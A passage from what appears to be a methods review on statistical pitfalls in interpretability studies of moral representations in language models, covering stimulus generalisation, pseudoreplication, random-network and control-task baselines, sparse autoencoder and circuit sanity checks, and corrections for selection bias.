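The uncertainty arises when a researcher makes a claim about other prompts. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate this with two possible titles for one paper. In the first, a brain area responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but it requires evidence that the result holds for other words. Similarly, a claim that a neuron responds to cruelty covers stories that nobody has tested.

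For a single model, the sample consists of prompts, and the p-value applies to the population they came from, but researchers seldom draw prompts at random from a defined population. Reblitz-Richardson's 240 sentence pairs came from 1,200 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written from human examples, and automatic checks had filtered them. Strictly, the results generalise to other sentences that the same procedure would produce.

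That limit can matter a great deal. Reblitz-Richardson built directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and validated, then compared them with the directions for the same foundations from the original sentences. The cosine similarities were only 0.07 to 0.21. All six were positive, but with five vignettes per foundation, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement was noise and how much came from the change of text. A p-value based on either set alone would not have revealed this disagreement.

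Pseudoreplication means counting data points instead of independent samples. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives the example of ten rats tested on three days each. If researchers treat the 30 scores as 30 animals, a *t* statistic of 2.1 has a p-value of 0.045, but with the correct count of ten the p-value is 0.069. In a more extreme example, the true population average is 50, and researchers test whether it differs from 50 using ten measurements on each of two rats. Treating these as 20 independent samples gives a p-value of 0.00000027, while using one average per rat gives 0.287. More measurements on the same two rats would narrow the incorrect confidence interval without adding any information about other rats.

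Lazic checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found the error in 12 per cent of the papers. Another 36 per cent may have contained it but gave too little information to tell. In a language model study, each story is like a rat, and its tokens, its paraphrases and repeated samples of the model's answer are like repeated measurements of that rat. Two hundred tokens from each of 50 stories make 10,000 data points but only 50 independent observations.

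### More models, the same stories

A study that tests several models on the same stories has two samples, one of models and one of stories. If *n* models respond to *m* stories, the variance of the average response is

*P*/*n* + *S*/*m* + *E*/(*nm*),

where *P* is the variance between models, *S* the variance between stories that all the models share, and *E* the remaining variance. Adding models reduces the first and third terms but not the second. If the researcher averages over the stories and then runs a test across models, she leaves out *S*/*m*, and her result applies only to the stories she used.

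This was also standard practice in brain imaging studies of people. In a random sample of 100 fMRI experiments, Westfall and colleagues found 63 that used several stimuli and clearly called for generalising beyond them. They reanalysed existing datasets with a model that let the response vary between stimuli, and found that the usual method had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200 per cent in most of the datasets.

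Their simulations show that scanning more people makes the error worse. With moderate variation between stimuli, allowing for that variation reduced the standardised effect by 17 per cent in studies of 16 people and 64 stimuli, but by 67 per cent in studies of 64 people and 16 stimuli. This is because data from more people give a more precise measurement of the peculiarities of a few stimuli. The problem disappears if every participant sees different stimuli. This is easy to arrange for language models, but it prevents comparing them on identical text.

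Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used the appropriate analysis for a study of models' answers. They put a short, irrelevant passage before a moral question, describing something pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a relaxed breakfast or a foul-smelling stranger. They used ten passages of each kind and paired every passage with every scenario. They then fitted a mixed-effects model with "crossed random effects", which gives each scenario and each passage its own random shift, so the uncertainty in the results reflects the small number of passages.

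This made a large difference. On 500 everyday situations, Gemma-3-4B gave the verdict "It's acceptable" an average probability of 46 per cent after neutral passages and 29 per cent after pleasant ones. If the 5,000 answers in each condition were independent, this gap of 17 percentage points would be at least 17 standard errors. In the mixed-effects model, the p-value after Holm's correction was 0.75. Correcting for 60 comparisons explains part of that high p-value, but a gap of 17 standard errors would still have been clearly significant. The effect must have varied so much between passages that ten of each kind were too few to establish a difference between pleasant and neutral text in general.

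The study's largest shift in choosing the moral action also shrinks when neutral passages are the comparison. When one of two actions was clearly right, Llama-3.2-3B chose it with a probability of 96 per cent without a passage and 66 per cent after an unpleasant one. But the probability was 75 per cent after a neutral passage, so most of the drop came from adding any text at all. The remaining 9 points were only just significant (p = 0.046).

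One of the study's tests has a null hypothesis that is almost certainly false. Shaw and colleagues tested whether the average absolute change in probability was above zero. Absolute values are never negative, so the average is positive even if a passage moves some answers up and others down by chance. Many of these p-values are below 10⁻³⁰, but they show little more than that the passages changed the answers. The change after neutral text is a much better baseline than zero. For the harder dilemmas, the average change in Gemma-3-4B was 14.6 percentage points after both neutral and pleasant passages, and 16.3 after unpleasant ones.

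### When a few dilemmas carry the effect

A valid permutation test can give a significant result because of a few items. Suppose a neuron responds more to the moral sentence in 5 of 50 minimal pairs, by the same amount each time, and shows no difference in the other 45. When the researcher swaps labels within pairs, only those five pairs affect the result, and all five keep the observed sign in one shuffle out of 32. The one-sided p-value is therefore 0.03, even though 90 per cent of the pairs show no difference. If the five pairs are all about physical injury, it would be inaccurate to call this a "moral neuron".

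Something similar happened in a well-known 2001 study of human moral judgement. Joshua Greene and colleagues reported that people took longer to approve of "personal" harms, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others, than to disapprove of them. They took this as support for a dual-process theory, in which emotional reactions make people reject such acts and slower, controlled reasoning leads people to approve of them because they save more lives.

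McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, re-examined the reaction times. Several dilemmas involved personal harm for no good reason, and people condemned these quickly, which lowered the average time for disapproval. In the dilemmas where harming someone would save more lives, approval took no longer than disapproval.

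In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) accepted that the original effect was an artefact and agreed that researchers should analyse results item by item. But he argued that his critics had overstated the consequences for the theory, which had support from brain imaging, patients with brain damage and newer behavioural experiments. In *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, Moore, Lee and colleagues applied similar methods to another dataset and also defended the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas.

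The experiment that Greene considered most relevant used only dilemmas with a real conflict. Participants judged them with and without a second task that occupied their attention. The extra task slowed judgements in favour of harming one person to save several, but not judgements against it. This difference also appeared when the researchers analysed the data by dilemma.

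## Comparison with untrained networks and arbitrary labels

If a moral probe passes a permutation test with shuffled labels, the model's hidden states contain some information about which texts are moral. They nearly always do, because they are computed from the text's words, which carry that information. Even a probe on a network with random weights could pass. To find out what the model has learned, a researcher can compare the probe's results with those from an untrained network or from arbitrary labels.

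### How much the words reveal

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 240 pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Probes on the hidden states of OLMo-2 1B after 36,000 steps of the model's training averaged 95 per cent accuracy across layers. A classifier that used only word counts, without a language model, reached 86 per cent. Chance is 50 per cent, so word counts alone were enough for 36 of the probes' 45 points above chance.

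A random network can pass on much of this information because it gives every word its own vector, even though the vector is arbitrary. The average of a sentence's vectors reflects how often each word appears, and a probe can learn from labelled examples what "betrayed" contributes to that average. Random layers distort the vectors, but each hidden state still includes the previous one, so a probe can often still recover the words.

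How much a probe recovers depends on the data. A probe on OLMo-2's hidden states before training scored only 59 per cent on the 240 pairs, far below the word-count baseline. An untrained network can therefore be the easier baseline to beat, and a study of moral probes needs both baselines.

To make single words less useful, Reblitz-Richardson also compiled 200 pairs that keep the action the same and change one or two mild words, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. The probe trained on three of the four types of pair and classified the fourth, which shared almost none of its changed words with the others. Its accuracy was 85 per cent in the fully trained model, compared with 60 per cent for word counts and 55 per cent for the untrained network.

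This is much better evidence that the model learned something relevant. But word counts don't capture any relation between "protect" and "safe", while a trained model's word vectors probably reflect that both are pleasant. A classifier that averaged those vectors would be a harder baseline to beat, and might do well just by telling pleasant words from unpleasant ones.

### One hundred untrained copies

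Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that untrained networks are the field's equivalent of the dead salmon, because many interpretability methods find plausible explanations in them. They propose running the whole method on many randomised networks, counting how often it does as well as on the real one, and using the permutation-test formula to turn that count into a p-value. They tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each.

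| | Sentiment | Parts of speech | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT | BERT | Pythia-160m |
| Data | 1,000 sentences from film reviews | 500 sentences | Names of places around the world |
| Probe's input | Average hidden state of a sentence | Hidden state of each token | Average hidden state of a name |
| Weights randomised | All | All | All except the embeddings |
| Trained model against guessing | Better at every layer, with large effects | Better, especially in the middle layers | Far better, even from the embeddings alone |
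| Trained model against random networks | Not significantly better at any layer | Significantly better only in the middle layers | Significantly better by the final layers |

In the sentiment task, every layer of BERT (a language model from 2018) scored well above chance, but none did significantly better than the untrained copies. With 100 copies and a threshold of 0.05, a layer fails the test if at least five copies match its score. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its lead over the copies grew in the later layers, and a larger set of reviews might have made the difference significant.

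For parts of speech, the effects were much smaller when the baseline was random networks instead of guessing. Méloux and colleagues warn that the layers that failed this test may still contain grammatical information. Much of that information is available from the words themselves and is still present after random layers process them, so the test measures what training added.

The location probes predicted latitude and longitude. Their R², the share of the variation they predicted, was about 0.45 on the trained embeddings alone and about 0.38 at the last layer after the embeddings had passed through random blocks. Trained blocks did slightly better than random ones, and the gap was about 25 standard deviations by the final layers, compared with about 100 between the embeddings and guessing.

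A gap of 25 standard deviations may be a small difference in R² if the random networks all score nearly the same, because the standard deviation here measures how much those networks differ from one another. It doesn't include variation from the choice of places, since every network processed the same ones.

Random blocks also lose information, so a trained layer can beat them without adding any. A layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random baseline of 0.38 but predict locations less well than the embeddings it started from. To claim that the layers build up a representation of space, or of care, a researcher needs to show that they beat the embeddings too.

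### Choosing a random comparison

Méloux and colleagues list several ways to randomise a network and note that they test different things. The table also includes random directions, which are common in steering studies.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What beating it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and text | Training made the information easier to read | Whether the layers improved on the embeddings |
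| Random blocks, trained embeddings | What the model learned about single words | Trained blocks keep or add more than random ones | Whether they add anything |
| Early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) | Architecture and some of the training | Later training strengthened the result | What the later training taught |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles | The result depends on particular neurons or coordinates | Whether a probe's success required training |
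| Random directions of the same length | The trained model and the size of the change | The chosen direction is not arbitrary | Whether it concerns morality |

Rotating the hidden states is not a useful comparison for a linear probe fitted afterwards, because the probe can produce the same scores. The probe's score for a hidden state *h* is *w* · *h*, where *w* is its vector of weights. If a rotation *R* turns *h* into *Rh*, a probe with weights *Rw* gives (*Rw*) · (*Rh*) = *w* · *h*. This holds even if the fit penalises long weight vectors, because a rotation preserves length. A rotation can, however, test a claim about single neurons. If the best of 10,000 neurons separates moral from neutral prompts no better than the best of 10,000 random mixtures of them, the individual neurons are not special in this respect.

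Early checkpoints can show when a result appears, but the timing may depend on the test set. In OLMo-2, average accuracy passed 70 per cent after 1,000 steps for the moral pairs that differ in one loaded word, 2,000 for sentiment, 5,000 for the moral pairs with mild words and 6,000 for grammar. The sets that passed 70 per cent sooner are also easier to separate by word counts, which give accuracies of 86, 80, 63 and 59 per cent respectively. Reblitz-Richardson therefore does not treat the timing as evidence that the model learned to combine words.

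Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure emerges from pretraining, the initial training to predict text. Their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models shows that tuning did not create the separation between foundations, but measuring how much pretraining added requires a comparison with an untrained copy of the model. The untrained copy's hidden states might also separate some posts, because a direction built from vignettes about betrayal could respond to the same words in Reddit posts.

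Random directions can be far too weak a baseline. In the study of six moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of each of the 15 dilemma directions lay in the plane of its two foundations' own directions. The average was 11.8 per cent of the direction's squared length. That is more than a hundred times the 2/2,048, or about 0.1 per cent, expected of a random direction in 2,048 dimensions, but only 2.7 times the 4.4 per cent that lay in the planes of foundations the dilemma did not involve. The second ratio falls to 2.3 when averaged over all layers instead of taken at each dilemma's best layer.

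### Random labels for real words

A probe may also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these random tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

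They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes the word easier to identify.

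For a moral probe, a researcher could give each main verb a random label, so that every sentence with "betrayed" or "painted" counts as moral and every sentence with "greeted" or "stole" as neutral. This control is informative only if the training and test sentences have verbs in common. If a fraction *q* of the test sentences contain a verb from the training set, perfect memorisation gives an expected accuracy of *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, which is 75 per cent for *q* = 0.5 and 50 per cent for *q* = 0. If all the test verbs are new, even a probe with a huge capacity for memorising would look selective.

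The random labels should preserve any other pattern a probe could exploit, so paraphrases of a story need to share a label here too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to the position of a hidden state in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed, and copying succeeds more often for earlier positions. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

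Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74 per cent on a control task, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. The method would have ranked last in the comparison on selectivity, although the paper's other tests indicated that it was the best. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Hidden states that make words easy to identify also make random labels easy to learn, so low selectivity does not prove that a model lacks the information of interest.

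### Interpretable features in random transformers

SAEs learn without labels, so memorised labels cannot explain the features they find. But in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found easily described features even in random networks. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three untrained versions of each. They randomly redrew all the weights in one version and all except the word embeddings in another. The third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word's vector, so a word got a different vector each time it appeared.

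A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE, then used them to judge whether marked words had activated each feature. It did about as well for random networks as for trained ones in many settings, especially in the larger models. It was close to chance for the noise control.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose a word's vector is *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are many possible features and *z* is mostly zeros, so only a few features are present. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The same few features are present, each with a new vector, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Toy experiments also suggested that random networks can make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more.

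Features in random networks usually responded to one word or a few, at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. A "mentions of injury" feature could therefore earn a high score in a random network by detecting the word "hurt". Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores can't establish that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more.

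In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One baseline fixed the features' vectors at random values, another fixed the patterns that activate the features at random values, and a third kept the vectors close to their random starting points. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when probes used a few features to detect a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers edited the model through its features.

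Training can still change vectors considerably while keeping them "close to random". The third baseline required each vector to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A vector at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to the starting point, far more than would be expected by chance in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. This baseline explained only about 6 per cent less variance than ordinary SAEs, but part of its success may come from what it learned.

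In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues also trained four types of SAE on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. If real models behave similarly, a search for "care features" could miss a rare moral feature and find a feature for a common word instead.

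### Circuits against random circuits

A circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that supposedly carries out one task. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits, two built by hand into artificial models and four from trained language models. An ideal circuit would perform as well as the whole model, leave the rest of the model with no information about the task, and have no unnecessary connections. The two artificial circuits met all three standards. Of the four from trained models, a circuit for continuing repeated text met two, one for completing programming documentation met one, and the other two met none.

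Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. All four discovered circuits did better than chance, and two of them reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about half the connections from one of these two, and a fifth from the other, with little effect. So a circuit can be far better than random and still include many parts that its task does not need.

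Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random connections from outside that circuit. When the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, removing the documentation circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing random connections.

Comparing discovered circuits with random ones can mislead if the circuits differ in size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often reasonable changes to an analysis altered the conclusion about a circuit. Among circuits of equal size, the conclusion changed less often for discovered circuits (27 per cent) than for random ones (42 per cent). Across all sizes, it changed more often for discovered circuits (73 against 68 per cent), because random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touched every component of the model and so always gave the same conclusion.

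*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) uses too few random draws to support the probability it reports. It compares a clustering score of 0.191 with the scores of ten random groupings of the same examples, the highest of which was 0.151. It reports a probability of 0.00 that a random grouping would score as high as 0.191, but with ten draws the permutation formula cannot give a value below 1/11, or about 0.09. The observed score is three standard deviations above the random average, so more draws might well confirm the result.

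### What training adds besides ethics

A model that outperforms its untrained copy has not necessarily learned about morality, because it also learns grammar, topics and emotional tone from the same text. In the study of six foundations, the probes for the foundations and for six non-moral concepts all reached 100 per cent accuracy at their best layer. An untrained network would probably have scored lower on all twelve. The perfect scores are also imprecise, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for 16 correct answers out of 16 extends down to 79 per cent.

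A moral probe may be about equally accurate even on models trained on different texts. Reblitz-Richardson took OLMo-2 after 1,000 training steps and continued training separate copies on fables and fairy tales, on statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on Darwin's writing. The moral probe's best accuracy was then 74, 75 and 75 per cent respectively. Comparing each copy with an untrained network would have given nearly the same result for all three, although only the first two had trained on moral texts.

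Random attention heads are a similarly weak comparison. The heads that Liga and colleagues located mattered much more to moral judgements than random heads did, but they mattered just as much to judgements of bad manners.

Even if a probe performs no better on a trained model than on its untrained copy, the moral information it detects may still affect the trained model's output. For example, a probe could detect the word "betrayed" equally well in both. The untrained network produces meaningless text whatever the sentence contains, but the word may lead the trained model to state that someone acted wrongly.

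## Estimating an effect after selection

Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels gives a researcher a valid p-value, but it does not correct the effect size. If her selected neurons have an average *d* of 0.73, she still needs to know how much of that comes from the search. She can measure the neurons again on prompts that were not used to select them, or estimate how much the search added and subtract it.

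### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

Sample splitting requires only independent prompts. The researcher randomly divides them into a selection set and an estimation set. She searches the first set, fixes her list of neurons, and computes *d* for those neurons on the second. Noise in the second set did not influence the choice, so the new estimates have no selection bias. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, note that the search can be informal. The researcher may pick a layer by looking at a graph, which a permutation test could not repeat.

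In the example of 10,000 neurons, each half contains 25 moral and 25 neutral prompts. Using half the prompts raises the standard error of *d* from 0.20 to 0.28 and the cut-off for p < 0.001 from 0.66 to 0.93. The table assumes that every neuron has a true *d* of 0.2.

| | Same 50 prompts per group for both steps | 25 to select, 25 to measure | 50 to select, 50 new ones to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
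| Chance that a neuron passes | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Neurons selected | 110 | 49 | 110 |
| Mean *d* in the selection set | 0.73 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| Mean *d* reported | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 95% interval for one neuron | ±0.39, but invalid | ±0.55 | ±0.39 |

Splitting the prompts removes the bias but finds fewer than half as many neurons and measures each one less precisely. It also increases the share of selected neurons that don't respond to moral prompts. In the earlier case where only 1,000 of the 10,000 neurons respond, selecting with all the prompts found about eleven that respond and nine that don't, while selecting with half the prompts finds about five that respond and nine that don't.

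Writing new prompts avoids these losses, and 25 per group would be enough to match the precision of the split. However, new prompts may differ from the old ones. If they are less vivid, for example, the measured effect will fall for that reason as well as because the selection bias is gone. A random split keeps the two sets similar, so it is better for measuring how much the search inflated an effect. New prompts are better for the final claim because they can also show whether the effect persists when the wording changes.

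*Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* cites simulations in which splitting the data evenly was a good compromise between accurate selection and accurate estimation. Brain imaging researchers can split participants instead of prompts. *Selective Inference in fMRI* (Davenport, 2018) describes using half the participants to find significant voxels and the other half to estimate the effect.

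The result of a single split depends on which prompts land in each half. *Is Seeing Believing?*, a guide to statistics for cancer genomics, describes a remedy in which researchers repeat the split many times and combine the p-values for each variable. One valid way to combine them is to double their median.

### Rotating the halves

Cross-fitting uses every prompt for both selection and measurement, but in separate rounds. The researcher selects on half of the prompts and measures on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results.

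Selection on the two halves may yield different units. If half A yields layer 14 and half B yields layer 17, the average of the two measurements estimates how well a layer does, on average, when this procedure selects it from 25 prompts per group. It does not describe either layer specifically. A claim about layer 14 can use only the measurement from half B.

With neurons, the two halves can produce almost entirely different selections. If all 10,000 neurons have a true *d* of 0.2, about 49 are selected in each half, but the expected number selected in both is 10,000 × 0.0049², or 0.24. The two lists of "moral neurons" would usually have no members in common, even though the cross-fitted average would correctly be about 0.2. A researcher who names particular neurons should therefore report how often each one was selected.

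Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow when samples are small and the candidates are equally good. The usual formula treats the two measurements as independent, but they tend to be high or low together. Suppose layers 14 and 17 are equally good. If layer 14 scores higher by chance in both halves, it is selected both times and both measurements are too high. If layer 14 scores higher in A and layer 17 scores higher in B, the layer selected in each half is the one that scored lower in the other, so both measurements are too low. With independent errors, the correlation between the two measurements is 1/π, or 0.32, and a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true value only about 92 per cent of the time.

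Studies that train probes often have to choose a layer as well as fit a classifier. Nested cross-validation keeps both steps away from the final test:

1. Set aside one fifth of the prompts.
2. Divide the rest into four parts. For each of 32 layers, train a probe on three parts and score it on the fourth, until each part has served as the test.
3. Choose the layer with the best average score and train its probe again on all four parts.
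4. Score that probe on the fifth that was set aside.
5. Repeat with each fifth in turn and average the five scores from step 4.

This requires training 5 × (4 × 32 + 1) = 645 linear probes, which takes little compute. The winning score in step 3 is too high because it is the best of 32, so only the scores from step 4 are suitable to report. As in cross-fitting, the five rounds may choose different layers, in which case the average score describes the procedure rather than any single layer.

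### Correcting for the cut-off

A researcher with too few prompts to set some aside can use them all for the search and correct for the selection in her calculations. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, state the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, scientists measure many quantities with a standard error of 1 and test only those with estimates above 1 or below −1. The usual cut-off of 1.96 then gives false positives in 16 per cent of the tests of true null hypotheses. Raising the cut-off to 2.41 brings the rate back to 5 per cent.

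In the neuron example, a neuron passes the search only if its estimate is at least 3.29 standard errors from zero. A 5 per cent error rate among the neurons that pass requires a higher cut-off of 4.06 standard errors, or a *d* of 0.81.

The same reasoning gives a corrected effect size. Let *z* be the neuron's estimate divided by its standard error, μ its true effect in the same units, and *c* the cut-off. The ordinary likelihood of μ is φ(*z* − μ). Dividing it by the probability that a neuron with that true effect passes gives the conditional likelihood, as Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, set it out for genetic studies:

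*L*(μ) = φ(*z* − μ) / [Φ(μ − *c*) + Φ(−μ − *c*)].

The corrected estimate is the μ that makes this largest. It is also the true effect for which the average estimate that passes would equal the one observed. With *c* = 3.29 and a standard error of 0.2, the results are:

| Measured *d* | Corrected *d* |
|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 |

The correction is large near the cut-off and small well above it. It is also unstable, since raising the measured *d* from 0.73 to 0.80, about a third of a standard error, more than doubles the corrected value. For a measured *d* of 0.73, the likelihood is almost flat for true values from 0.1 to 0.5, where it is always at least 88 per cent of its maximum. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.06 to 1.07, about as wide as the one from a split sample.

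Forde and colleagues also describe an estimate that uses the mean of the likelihood curve instead of its peak, which gives 0.42 for the same neuron. The peak does better when the true effect is close to zero, and the mean does better when it is further away, so a third estimate averages the two and gives 0.33 here. In their comparison on simulated and real genetic data, methods based on conditional likelihood tended to perform poorly.

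If the researcher chose the best layer instead of applying a fixed cut-off, the runner-up's estimate replaces *c*. Suppose the best layer's estimate is 0.91, with a standard error of 0.2 and independent errors. If the runner-up's estimate is 0.50, the corrected interval is 0.44 to 1.30, close to the ordinary one of 0.52 to 1.30. If the runner-up's estimate is 0.85, the corrected interval is −1.56 to 1.24, which is too wide to be useful. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that such intervals can have infinite expected width.

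Adding a little random noise to the data before selection, then using the original data for the corrected estimate, makes the intervals much shorter. *Inference for location and height of peaks of a standardized field* (2025) does this for the peaks of a smooth noisy signal. In data carving, the researcher selects using part of the data but estimates from all of it, correcting only for what the selection used. Fithian and colleagues show that this is more powerful than splitting. All these methods need a separate derivation for each selection rule, which is impossible if the researcher cannot write her rule down.

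Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, derived such a test for neural networks that classify recordings of brain activity. A saliency map highlights the parts of one recording that most influenced the classification, so there is no second recording to test it on. On pure noise, the ordinary test gave too many false positives, while the conditional test kept the false positive rate to 5 per cent. The calculation requires the network to be piecewise linear, and they note that some components of graph transformers are not. Selecting neurons by a cut-off on their measured effects avoids this difficulty, because the formula above needs only the estimates and their standard errors.

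### Intervals for a whole list of neurons

In 2005, Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed a less demanding standard for researchers who report many selected effects: the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true values. A researcher who reports *R* of *m* neurons can limit this rate to 5 per cent by giving each reported neuron an interval with confidence level 1 − 0.05 × *R*/*m*. This works for simple selection rules when the estimates are independent.

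For 110 neurons selected from 10,000, the confidence level is 99.945 per cent, which widens the intervals from ±0.39 to ±0.69. A neuron that measured 0.73 gets an interval from 0.04 to 1.42, which contains the true value of 0.2. But the interval is centred on 0.73, so a reader who looks only at the midpoint will overestimate the effect.

An error rate that holds on average can also be exceeded for particular selections. Neufeld and colleagues simulated choosing a winner from candidates of which one had a true effect of four standard errors and the rest had none. Intervals with a Bonferroni correction and a nominal level of 90 per cent contained the winner's true effect in 98 per cent of all datasets, but in only 81 per cent of those where the wrong candidate won. A researcher who picked the wrong layer would therefore also be more likely to misjudge its effect. Conditional intervals keep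 their nominal level whichever candidate wins, so Neufeld and colleagues prefer them.

### Splitting one estimate in two

*Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) splits each observation instead of dividing the observations into groups. Suppose a researcher has only a published estimate of 0.73 for a neuron, with a standard error of 0.2. She draws 0.05 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. She adds this to half of 0.73 to get one part, 0.415, which leaves 0.315 as the other. Doubling the parts gives two estimates, 0.83 and 0.63, with independent errors and standard errors of 0.28, just as if she had split the prompts. She can use the first for selection and the second for measurement. *Data fission* (2021) develops the same idea and also covers cases where the two parts are not independent but their relationship is known.

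The method works only if the errors are normal and she knows their size. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) stresses the need to know their size. To choose among 32 layers, she would also need to know how the layers' errors are correlated, because the added noise must be correlated in the same way. Neufeld and colleagues thinned gene counts from cells of a single type, where few real differences should exist. They still got too many small p-values, probably because the counts did not follow the assumed distribution.

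### Using the other 9,999 neurons

The conditional estimate for each neuron ignores the other neurons. But if very few neurons in a model respond to moral prompts, a high estimate is more likely to be due to chance. Empirical Bayes methods use the estimates for all the neurons, including those that failed the cut-off, to determine how far to shrink each estimate.

Forde and colleagues describe a version based on Tweedie's formula. The researcher divides every estimate by its standard error, fits a smooth curve *p*(*z*) to the distribution of the results, and computes

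corrected *z* = *z* + the slope of log *p* at *z*.

Far out in the upper tail, the curve falls, so its slope is negative and the formula shrinks the estimate. The result is the average true effect of neurons with the same original estimate, and she can calculate it without knowing how the true effects are distributed.

Suppose that 9,000 neurons have no effect and 1,000 have a true *d* of 0.2. A neuron with a measured *d* of 0.73 has *z* = 3.65, where the slope is −2.93. Adding the slope to *z* gives a corrected *z* of 0.72, and multiplying by the standard error of 0.2 gives a corrected *d* of 0.14. If instead all 10,000 neurons have a true *d* of 0.2, the slope is −2.65, the corrected *z* is 1.00, and the corrected *d* is exactly 0.20. The conditional estimate is 0.24 in both cases because it does not depend on the other neurons.

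The formula is least reliable for the largest estimates, where the researcher most needs it. In the first case only about five of the 10,000 neurons would measure above 0.73, so she would have to estimate the slope from very few points. Forde and colleagues note that this is why other methods can beat empirical Bayes for the largest effects. If a single neuron had a true *d* of 0.7 among thousands of weak ones, the formula would shrink its estimate far too much. The formula also cannot remove errors that the neurons share. If the moral prompts happen to be unusually vivid and this raises every estimate, the whole curve shifts, and so do the corrected values.

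Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested shrinkage on 167 online experiments, each paired with a replication. Shrinking all the estimates by a common rule reduced the average error by 12 per cent, and letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments reduced it by 21 per cent. The ordinary 90 per cent intervals already had 92 per cent coverage, so selection had probably distorted the estimates only to a limited extent in these data.

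They also explain that shrinkage is enough when a researcher selects among many neurons whose true effects follow the assumed distribution, but that she needs a further correction for the cut-off if she tests one neuron on many prompt sets and keeps only the sets where it did well.

### Resampling the search

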